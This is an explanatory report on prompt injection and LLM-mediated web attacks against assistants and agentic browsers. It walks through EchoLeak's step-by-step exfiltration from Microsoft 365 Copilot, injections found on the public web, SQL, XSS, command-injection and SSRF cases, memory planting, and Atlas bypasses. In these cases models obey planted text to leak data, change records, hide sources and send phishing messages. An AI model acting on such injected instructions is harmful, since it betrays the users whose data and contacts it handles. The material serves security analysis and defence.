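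Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on what it calls early evidence, that its new defences cut the reasoning data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The figure does not cover ordinary answers, and Anthropic can only count the distillers it has noticed. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company does not know how long the defences will remain effective.

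These measures also affect honest customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that developers need to see a model's reasoning because it is often the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. Clubic reports that some developers had to rewrite their software to suit Anthropic's new restrictions. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, even when the customer gets no answer. The company puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, but if that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 in every million honest requests could still be wrongly blocked.

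Account checks are the most direct measure against large-scale distillation. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that distillers had exploited most often. The American agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. A start-up could show the same pattern on the day it launches a product. A stolen provider key would get past sign-up checks, because it belongs to a customer the provider has already approved.

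The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This seems a poor choice for any service that people rely on. If the provider mistook a customer for a distiller, the customer would get worse answers and have no reason to doubt them. Refusing the request would at least let the customer know that something was wrong.

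## How does text that an application reads become an instruction?

When a customer asks the bank's assistant what is new, the application joins the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the messages in the inbox into one sequence of tokens, and the model continues the sequence. The model processes the messages with the same calculation as the developer's instructions, even if a stranger wrote some of them.

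### One request, followed through

Suppose the system prompt instructs the assistant to start a transfer only when the customer asks for one. The customer types "What's new?", the model outputs a call to the tool that fetches messages, and the application runs the tool. It returns two messages, one from the customer's landlord and one from a stranger. The stranger's message includes a paragraph instructing whoever handles the inbox to make a payment.

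The application adds both messages to the conversation and calls the model again. Each message has a label for its role, such as system, user or tool. OpenAI publishes code for one of its message formats that turns the labelled conversation into a single list of tokens. The list ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates what comes next.

It does so one token at a time. If the list so far is *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, the model calculates

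P(*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the list and repeats the calculation. The developer's instructions, the role labels and the stranger's paragraph are all somewhere in *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>. If the tokens that follow form a summary, the customer gets a summary. If they form a request for the transfer tool, the application receives a request for a transfer.

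A role label in a prompt, such as "system" or "user", shifts the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, and training determines how far. Nothing guarantees that the model will follow the instructions of the role with more authority. By contrast, when a file is marked read-only, the operating system refuses every attempt to change it, however the program words its request.

An application can stop strangers from forging the labels by ensuring that message text never produces the reserved tokens, but this gives limited protection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models judge who wrote a passage by how it sounds rather than by its label. They measured how models internally represent the source of a text and found that models represented injected text as if it came from the trusted role it imitated. In one test, they put fake reasoning,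 written in the style of the model's own, into user prompts and tool outputs. This attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models that almost never failed without it. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any output, also predicted whether an attack would work.

A rule that the model must never follow instructions in fetched text would block some legitimate requests. For example, a customer may reasonably say, "Pay my landlord what he asks for in his message," which requires the model to take the amount from the message and act on it. Whether a sentence in the inbox counts as an instruction depends on what the customer meant, and the model has to work that out from a single sequence of text containing both the customer's request and the message.

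### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Suppose the bank's dashboard has a box for finding a payee by name. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting the typed text between two quotation marks. If that text contains a quotation mark, the database treats the mark as the end of the name and the rest of the text as part of the command.

A parameterised query removes this vulnerability because the database works out the structure of the command from a version with a placeholder, before it receives the name. Whatever the input contains, the database can then only compare it with the names on record. If someone types a fragment of SQL, the database looks for a payee with that name and finds none.

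An LLM interprets the developer's instructions and the stranger's message in the same calculation, with no earlier stage that fixes what the instructions mean. The application also needs the message to affect the answer, since a useful summary depends on the text it summarises. An LLM has to interpret the message as language to summarise it, whereas a database can find a payee without interpreting the name as language.

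In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C groups SQL injection with cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's text as code, and buffer overflows, in which data overwrites memory that the program relies on. In each case, the machine handles instructions and data differently, and a good fix enforces that difference. He argues that an LLM makes no such distinction, so marking the data and training the model can only approximate one.

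David C's post is more cautious about the lack of a complete fix than some summaries of it. He describes "current" models and calls it "very possible" that no such fix will come. He argues from how LLMs work, which doesn't prove that nobody could build a model with a real boundary. He does say that the risk "can't be mitigated", but he then lists ways to reduce it, so he evidently means that it can't be eliminated.

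David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by adding a check on whose behalf the program is acting, but an LLM has to infer this from text that an attacker may have written. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

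Google has reached a similar view about its own products. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Ye and colleagues' findings also support David C's view, because they suggest that a model can mistake even a correctly labelled message for something more trusted.

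He expects this problem to follow the same course as SQL injection, which attackers have used for nearly 30 years. He puts the peak of SQL injection at around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. It is now rare on websites because developers adopted safer defaults. The comparison may be too hopeful, since those developers had a complete fix available and only had to use it.

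### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Perez and Ribeiro with identifying two main forms in 2022. These are goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model do a different task from the one the developer set, and prompt leaking, where the attacker makes it reveal its hidden instructions. The developer usually bears the harm, because the attacker can reach only what the attacker's own account can reach.

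In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the application reads, and so can target somebody else's session. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier research had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4, but did not measure how often such attacks would happen.

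Greshake and colleagues compare a model reading untrusted text to a computer running arbitrary code. The comparison is accurate about what an attacker can ask for, but attacks through text are less reliable, because a model may ignore malicious instructions or follow only some of them, while a processor executes a malicious program as written.

Some attacks fall between the two categories. Greshake and colleagues mention a website that secretly adds a prompt to any text a visitor copies from it. A visitor who pastes that text into a chatbot submits the attacker's prompt as part of their own message. A developer who trusts everything in the chat box would miss this attack.

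Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. It needs only a user and a model, whereas prompt injection needs an application that mixes text from more and less trusted people. Training the model to refuse dangerous topics, a defence against jailbreaking, would not stop a stranger from triggering a transfer through the bank's assistant, because the assistant requests transfers as part of its normal work. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. Reddy and Gujral, for instance, list a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak among their examples of prompt injection.

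### What can carry an injection

Any content that reaches the prompt can carry an instruction. Greshake and colleagues described most of the carriers below, and calendar entries work the same way.

| Carrier | How it reaches the prompt | Why the user may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The assistant searches the web or summarises the open page | The page can hide text from human readers |
| Email | The assistant sorts or summarises the inbox | The user may never open the message |
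| Document | The user asks about a file | The text can be the same colour as the background |
| Calendar entry | An outsider sends an invitation, and the assistant later reads the day's appointments | The description may stay out of sight until the user opens the entry |
| Image | The model reads words in the picture | The words can be hard to see |
| Program code | A coding assistant reads someone else's code | Few people read every line of code they import |
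| Stored memory | The assistant saves text in one conversation and loads it in another | The original page or file is no longer on screen |

Hidden text works because people and models receive different versions of a page. A browser applies the page's styling and shows the result, while an application may extract all the words and discard the styling. White text on a white background then reaches the model as ordinary text. Greshake and colleagues tested this with the Bing chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open, and found that instructions invisible to the user affected the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for the recruiter's LLM to approve it.

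The visible part of an attack can be a short instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so a filter that checks only the first page misses the rest. An attacker can also encode the text and rely on the model to decode it, or put the instructions in an image, which text filters don't check.

If an assistant saves an attacker's injected sentence to memory as a fact about the user, it will add that sentence to later prompts, even after the user has deleted the document it came from. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a version of this on Google's Gemini in 2025. Google rated the risk as low, partly because Gemini notifies users when it saves a memory.

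### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Microsoft's office software, leak a company's private data. Before Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email that the search may then add to the prompt.

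Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' own account. The attack had to get past several defences in turn:

1. Microsoft scanned incoming content for prompt injections. The researchers worded their email as instructions to the person receiving it and never mentioned AI, and the scanner let it through.
2. Copilot had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it long and covered many ordinary workplace topics, so that questions on various subjects would bring part of it into the prompt.
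3. The email's instructions made the model choose the most sensitive information in its prompt, which could include internal files and earlier chat messages, and write it into a web address controlled by the attacker.
4. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one.
5. A link still needs a click, so the researchers had the model present the address as an image. Browsers load images automatically, and the request for the image delivers the whole address, including the stolen data.
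6. Copilot's web page allowed images only from an approved list of sites. One approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request, so the data left through it.

The email also contained an instruction to its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not list it among the sources for its answer. An employee would have seen little more than a broken image.

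Ravia calls the central step an "LLM scope violation". Without the employee's consent, text in an email from outside the company made Copilot use internal data that the sender could not access. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLM security, says the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. If any of these had been missing, the attacker could not have stolen anything through the email.

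Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. It is better described as a working demonstration on a production system, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to steal data from one.

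EchoLeak was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but the attack began only when they asked Copilot a question that retrieved the email. That condition gives little protection to people who use Copilot every day. Willison regarded the attack as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products. According to Ravia, the new element was that nobody had to point the assistant at the malicious text.

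Several of the broken defences were conventional code that engineers could fix, for example by making the filter catch the kind of link it had missed. The scanner is much harder to repair, because ordinary business email is full of instructions to the recipient. A scanner strict enough to stop every email like this one would probably also stop a lot of legitimate mail. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This avoids the problem but leaves Copilot with less of the user's mail to work from.

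### Injections on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for injections that people had already placed on websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for known patterns of wording, then checked the matches. Most of the data came from an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 12,075 injections on 9,681 pages, about eight pages in every million, and those pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

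The researchers also searched for more injections using Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The larger collection is useful for studying what injections look like, but not for estimating how common they are, because the added examples came from searches for injections.

Most of the injections were copies. Allowing for small changes in wording, 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common one appeared 3,504 times. The researchers sorted the full collection by aim, and some injections had more than one:

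| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
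| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of the people who wrote these injections are trying to stop programs that collect web pages from copying their sites. Only 13 injections were meant to obtain a system prompt or other secrets. Another 157 contained commands of the kind that delete files or database tables, which could do damage if an application passed the model's output to a system that runs commands. Job applicants or their supporters placed 48 injections that promoted a candidate.

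About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends with a page. The rest were in the page itself. The researchers reloaded those pages in January 2026 and could judge the visibility of 2,939 injections, of which 236 were visible to a person. The most common way to hide the text was to give it nearly the same colour as its background.

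Khodayari and colleagues describe the injections as highly durable, because 66% of the affected pages that were archived a year earlier already contained one. That figure probably exaggerates how long a typical injection lasts. They started from pages that had an injection in October 2025, so they missed any injections removed before then. When they checked in January, about a third of the injections in visible parts of the page structure had disappeared.

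To test whether the injections worked, the researchers then chose 100 differently worded ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four ways. They read all 5,200 answers and found that the models had followed the injection in 81, or 1.6%.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text without the page's markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
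| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text were fooled most often, at 8%. The researchers think the other formats preserve clues that a passage is hidden. However, some pages were too long for the models and caused errors, so the low figures for HTML and full responses partly reflect missing answers. Snapshots caused few errors, so their result fits the researchers' explanation, but they may also omit some hidden text, in which case the model never received the injection.

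Models without public weights pointed out the injection more often than any other group, in about a quarter of their trials. But in six trials across the study, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The 1.6% figure comes from testing mostly crude, widely copied injections on models that had no tools and could only write a summary. None of the injections had been adapted to a particular application. An attacker who studies one assistant could do considerably better, or worse if that assistant is well protected. Finding out how well current models resist such attacks requires separate, repeated tests on each model.

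Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It also found pranks, attempts at promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so both could be small.

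Both searches looked for familiar wording, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The EchoLeak email didn't mention AI and read like a note to a colleague, so such searches would probably have missed it even on a public page. Common Crawl also doesn't contain private inboxes, while the bank's assistant reads messages that strangers send to particular customers. A count of eight affected web pages in a million is therefore very weak evidence of how many of those messages contain an attack.

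## What happens when model output reaches a database, a server or a web page?

An LLM produces only text, which has no effect until another part of the application uses it. A database may run it as a query, a server may fetch an address it contains, and a browser may display it as part of a page. Security engineers call a place where data takes effect a sink, and they knew how untrusted text does harm at these sinks long before applications contained LLMs. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) uses the name "LLM-mediated web attacks" for attacks that reach these sinks through a model.

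### Queries that the model writes

In ordinary SQL injection, a programmer writes a query with a space for a value, and the attacker enters text there that the database runs as SQL. Some chatbots have no such space, because the model writes the whole query.

For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a job-listings site with a chatbot that queried its database. They used LangChain, a library that connects models to other software. LangChain sends the model the user's question and a description of the database tables, runs the query the model writes, and has the model turn the result into an answer. With LangChain's default prompt, a visitor could change someone else's phone number by asking the chatbot in plain English.

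The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One rule required the model to refuse any operation that changes data. The model followed it when an attacker demanded that it ignore its instructions, but broke it when the message also contained a made-up record of the chatbot carrying out the same request. Another rule limited answers to the logged-in user's own records. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record belonging to both users at once, which found nothing. The attacker got the address by claiming to be user 2. Both attacks worked in all 30 trials.

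An attacker could also put the instructions in a job advert and wait for the chatbot to retrieve it when answering someone else's question. One advert made the chatbot tell visitors that there were no jobs. This always worked on a chatbot that ran one query per question, and worked 60% of the time on one that could run several. A worse attack was possible on the second type, where an advert made the chatbot replace another user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the visitor's question as usual.

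These results are now mainly of historical interest. The main tests used GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 already resisted the email attack at the time. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques on newer models, but they did not try to refine the techniques.

### Code in a chat window

In 2024, Johann Rehberger found that DeepSeek's chat website was vulnerable to cross-site scripting, where a page runs an attacker's text as code (*DeepSeek AI*, Embrace The Red). He asked the model for a list of strings that testers use to detect this flaw, and the page ran one of them instead of displaying it.

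Running code in his own browser gained Rehberger nothing, so he looked for a way a stranger could supply the text. DeepSeek's site let users upload documents for analysis, so he prepared a text file that told the model to decode a string and output only the result. The result was HTML containing a script, which the browser ran as part of DeepSeek's page. The script read the token that kept the user logged in, and anyone with that token could take over the session. His demonstration only displayed the token, but he notes that sending it to another server would have been easy. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after he exchanged messages with the company.

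Rehberger encoded the script because filters and models often reject obvious attack code. A page can avoid depending on such filters by making the answer safe after any decoding, just before display. This is harder for a chat page than for a plain comment box, because users expect tables, formatted code and pictures, and the page has to handle each format safely. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-63872* (2025) lists another cross-site scripting flaw, in DeepSeek V3.2, where the script was in a model-generated SVG, an image format that can contain code.

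### Records that belong to someone else

A server lacks object-level authorization when it returns a record without checking that the user requesting it is allowed to see it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case in which a public chatbot looked up customers' orders. A visitor who typed an order number received the email address on that order, and could get the delivery address by asking further questions. All the order numbers had the same three letters followed by six digits, so there were at most a million to try. The chatbot did not limit how many a visitor could request.

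The attacker hardly needed prompt injection, since the chatbot was doing its normal job for the wrong person. Protection against SQL injection would not have helped, because the query was designed to accept an order number.

### Commands sent through a tool server

Command injection occurs when a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system, which runs part of it as a command. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) reports such a flaw in aws-mcp-server, which lets an assistant manage an Amazon cloud account. An independent developer, not Amazon, wrote it. It is a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to assistants, and it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

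The server checked that each command began with "aws" and did not directly call certain critical services, but an attacker could add a second command at the end. This would have been hard to exploit directly, because such servers usually run on a developer's own computer and accept no outside connections. Snyk's researchers reached it through a file in a code repository:

1. They hid encoded instructions in a comment, telling the model to add an extra command whenever it used the server.
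2. A developer copied the repository and referred to that file in Cursor, a code editor with an assistant. Copying the repository alone was not enough, because the file had to enter the prompt.
3. The developer asked for a list of their cloud storage, and the assistant requested the normal command with the extra one attached.
4. Cursor asked for approval. The request began with a familiar command, and Snyk expects that most people would approve it without thinking.

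Snyk reported the flaw on 8 April 2025, and the server's developer finished fixing it two days later. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-5277, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10 and no known exploitation. Snyk supplied that score. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail*, the American government's entry, also uses Snyk's score and contains no assessment of its own.

### Memories planted by a web page

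In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's credentials automatically, so a server without protection against this attack treats the request as genuine. Attackers have traditionally used this to change account settings or make payments.

In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use a forged request to write to ChatGPT's memory. According to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), when a logged-in user follows a malicious link, the page triggers the request, which adds hidden instructions to the memory without the user's knowledge. The instructions take effect when the user later asks for something legitimate. eSecurity Planet's *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser* adds that they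 persist across sessions and browsers. LayerX says the flaw affects people on any browser, but considers it especially dangerous in OpenAI's Atlas, whose users are logged in to ChatGPT by default.

LayerX withheld the technical details so that others could not repeat the attack. This was responsible, but it leaves outsiders with only the company's account of how well the attack works.

The model is not involved in planting the memory, so resistance to prompt injection does not prevent this step. The memory also doesn't have to contain an instruction. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give the example of a false payment address stored as a fact. If the bank's assistant had a memory, an attacker could plant a new account number for a customer's landlord. A scanner looking for instructions would find none. When the customer asked to pay the rent a month later, nothing in that conversation would show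 that the account number came from the malicious page.

### The TicketOracle experiment

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a concert website, to test how readily models help with this. Its assistant has one tool, which fetches a given web address and returns the response. The site also has an administration interface that can list and delete users and accepts requests only from the server itself. The assistant runs on that server, so its tool can reach the interface.

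The researchers deliberately left the tool without checks. They assume an attacker who has no password but knows that the tool exists and can guess common administrative addresses. The attacker puts the full address in the message, so the model only has to pass it on.

Four of the five scenarios are direct, with the attacker typing into the chat:

- find out whether a service is listening on a particular port, or numbered connection point, of the server;
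- obtain private user records;
- change data, for example by deleting a user;
- change data through an address that returns an empty response.

In the indirect scenario, the attacker plants instructions in a concert review, and the assistant reads them when an ordinary user asks about the concert. The researchers ran ten trials of each scenario on seven models in April 2026. They also tried a stricter system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It blocked every direct attack. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten, with the original prompt unless the heading says otherwise:

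| Model | Probe a port | Obtain user records | Change data | Change data, empty response | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
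| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the same application, Llama failed every direct trial, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed none. A model that resisted one attack did not always resist a more harmful one. GPT-oss, for example, never disclosed the user records but changed data in all ten trials of the ordinary version.

Most of the scores could understate the danger because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the assistant both fetched the address and reported the result. An assistant that deleted a user without mentioning it would have counted as safe. The exception was the empty-response scenario, where the researchers checked the server's log instead, so those zeros are more reliable.

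With the stricter prompt, successful attacks through a planted review rose from 6 to 10 on Llama and fell from 5 to 0 on GPT-oss. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama and blocked it on GPT-oss. However, they also added text to the attack to get round the stricter prompt, so although that prompt failed to protect Llama, the added text may have caused the rise.

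The list of permitted addresses failed because it was only text in the prompt. In the researchers' design, the model itself had to apply the list, and the tool would fetch any address it received, although they write that the list catches forbidden addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. The planted review contained a claim that the list now included an administrative address, and Llama acted on the claim. If code had checked each address against the list, no review could have changed the outcome.

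All ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation, so the prompt for each later trial included the model's earlier answers. Claude's refusals grew shorter over the trials, in one scenario going from long explanations almost to single words. Ten such trials are much weaker evidence than ten separate conversations. The zeros also come from attacks that the researchers did not tune to each model.

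### Does the model create the flaw?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw rather than creating a new one. They are right that most of the faulty code is outside the model. DeepSeek's page ran HTML that it should have made safe, the order system had no permission check, and aws-mcp-server mishandled commands. Engineers could fix all three without changing a model.

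But some of these flaws would have been nearly harmless without the model. For example, outsiders had no practical way to send commands to a server on a developer's own computer until an assistant could read a stranger's file and then call that server. Singh and colleagues say LLMs amplify old web vulnerabilities and make some of them exploitable again. Quarkslab describes a security exercise in which testers went from a low-privileged account to an administrator's through a chain of flaws that began with misplaced trust in an LLM.

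Developers also build dangerous sinks specifically for models. The LangChain chatbot in effect let visitors run any database command, which few programmers would allow through a text box on a public website. TicketOracle's designers deliberately let its tool accept any address instead of just the name of a concert, so the experiment provides no evidence of how often real developers make that choice.

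The argument does not cover attacks in which every tool works as intended. Snyk's researchers also used hidden text on a web page to attack an assistant that had a file-reading tool and a web-fetching tool. The file-reading tool wrongly opened any file on the machine, but the web-fetching tool worked as its developers intended when it sent the contents to the attacker. The transfer that a stranger triggers through the bank's assistant involves no conventional flaw.

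### Fixes at each sink

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian regard checks in the application's own code as the most important defence, because they work whether or not the model follows its instructions. Besides the flaws above, they discuss page templates, which can run expressions on the server, and XML, a document format that can make a carelessly written program open other files.

| Sink | Fix in ordinary code |
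|---|---|
| Database | Let programmers write the queries; otherwise restrict what the model's query can read and change |
| Web page | Make the answer safe for its exact place in the page, just before displaying it |
| Record lookup | Search only the records that the logged-in user may see |
| Operating-system command | Pass the program's name and its arguments separately, and allow only listed operations |
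| Assistant's memory | Reject requests from other sites, record where each memory came from, and ask the user to confirm important ones |
| Outgoing request | Accept an identifier, such as a concert's name, and build the address in code; block internal addresses |
| Page template | Insert the answer as a value, never as the template itself |
| XML file | Turn off the features that load outside content |

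An administration interface should also require its own login. A firewall at the edge of the network would not have protected TicketOracle's interface, because the assistant's requests never left the machine.

A prepared statement, the usual form of parameterised query, protects a database only when a programmer has already fixed the command's structure. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how much they spent on trains in March. If a programmer has written the query with gaps for the customer, the category and the month, the model supplies only "trains" and "March", and the server fills in the customer's number from the login. A prepared statement then works as well as it does on any website. If the model writes the whole query, an attacker can influence its structure, and using a prepared statement won't stop a command that lists everyone's payments.

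If the bank allows only queries that its programmers have written, the assistant can answer only questions they foresaw. Pedro and colleagues tested four ways to avoid this limit. A read-only database account prevents the model's queries from changing data, but still lets one customer read another's records. To prevent that, the researchers rewrote each query so that it could access only the current user's rows. If 12 of a million payments belong to the customer, a query for all payments returns those 12. Rewriting took under two milliseconds on average. PostgreSQL, the database they used, can apply the same kind of restriction itself through row-level security, provided the model's query cannot change the setting that identifies the customer.

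The application can also include the customer's own data in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to query the database. This works better for a short list of accounts than for years of payments, because longer prompts cost more and take longer to process.

None of these three measures stopped the job advert that made the chatbot claim there were no jobs. The query was legitimate, and the database correctly returned the advert's text. The fourth measure, a second LLM that inspected query results before the chatbot's model received them, caught the advert. Each check added about 0.4 seconds. Pedro and colleagues consider this only a partial defence because an attacker can try to inject instructions into the second model too.

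## What can a hijacked assistant reach in a browser, on a desktop and on a phone?

Many assistants now run on the user's own machine, whether in a browser, on a desktop or on a phone. Each platform has a rule that stops one site or program from reaching another's data. An assistant that works across sites, files or apps needs an exception to that rule, and anyone who hijacks the assistant can use the exception too.

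### How browsers keep sites apart

The same-origin policy prevents a script on one web page from reading a page from another origin. Two pages share an origin if they have the same protocol, host name and port. If a customer has their bank's dashboard open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the malicious page's script cannot read the balance, even if the malicious page embeds the dashboard in a frame.

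The same-origin policy restricts reading more than sending, so the malicious page can still make the browser send a request to the bank. This is how cross-site request forgery works. Websites usually prevent it by putting a secret token in their own forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. The malicious page cannot supply the token because the policy stops it from reading the form.

An agentic browser contains an assistant that can read pages and, in many products, click and type. If a stranger's text causes the assistant to make a payment, the assistant can open the bank's real form, fill it in and submit it along with its token. The bank's server receives a genuine form from the user's session. The browser has no violation to block either, because the instruction passed from one site to the other through the assistant's prompt, without any script reading another site's page.

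### What seven browsers allowed

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They built pages on two domains, then asked each assistant to summarise them, answer questions about them or type into them. They tested the ordinary and agent modes of Atlas, OpenAI's browser, separately.

| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Reads other sites' tabs | Types into a page when asked | Runs its own code in a page |
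|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | After switching to agent mode | No |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
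| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who wants to steal data needs an assistant that can read another site's content and send it somewhere. Atlas in agent mode, Comet, Chrome and Claude for Chrome could do both. Copilot could read several tabs at once but could not type into a page, so an attacker had no obvious way to send stolen text out. Firefox was the safest because its assistant received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it.

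The researchers stole page content through Atlas's agent mode in two ways. In the first, a malicious page embedded a frame from another site, and the assistant copied the frame's contents into a form that sent them to the attacker. This would often fail on the real web, because sensitive sites can refuse to load inside other sites' pages. In the second, a malicious frame, such as an advertisement, took content from the page around it. This is more worrying, because many respectable sites carry advertisements.

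They found the same conditions in the other three browsers but no injection that worked there. They had not tried very hard to find one, because they were studying what happens after an injection succeeds. In their basic test, the user asked the assistant to follow the page's instructions, and only Atlas did.

Two other weaknesses do not depend on instructions in a page. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that a page displayed as dots. Atlas, Chrome and Comet combined information from different sites in their chat history, which gives a fake bank page another way to plant false information, such as a wrong phone number.

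OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity declined it too, according to a later account from the University of Washington, where both researchers work. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. OpenAI's objection had some merit, because a demonstration that assumes the assistant will obey does not show how easily a stranger could make it obey. But by then another group had already sent OpenAI an attack that included the step of making the assistant obey.

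### A comment on X and a customer's accounts

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks that began with a comment under a post on X. In the first, a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment sent Atlas to the attacker's website, where further instructions presented extra steps as part of the sign-up. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it.

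Zenity calls this technique "intent collision" because the assistant merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. Zenity describes the attack as "zero-click", but, as with EchoLeak, it begins only when the user makes a request that leads the assistant to read the planted text.

Atlas had four safeguards against this sort of attack. Three were checks for malicious pages, for prompt injections, and for whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site. The fourth was an instruction in the system prompt to ask before sending a message. Zenity got past all four by changing what the assistant read. The system prompt instruction was the weakest safeguard, because the planted text could claim that the user had already agreed.

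The second attack made Atlas add a tablet to an Amazon basket and change the delivery address to the attacker's, but Atlas stopped at the final purchase button every time. After a couple of days of trying, Zenity concluded that ordinary code, not the model, was blocking the click. This is plausible, but Zenity inferred it from failed attempts and did not have Atlas's code to confirm it.

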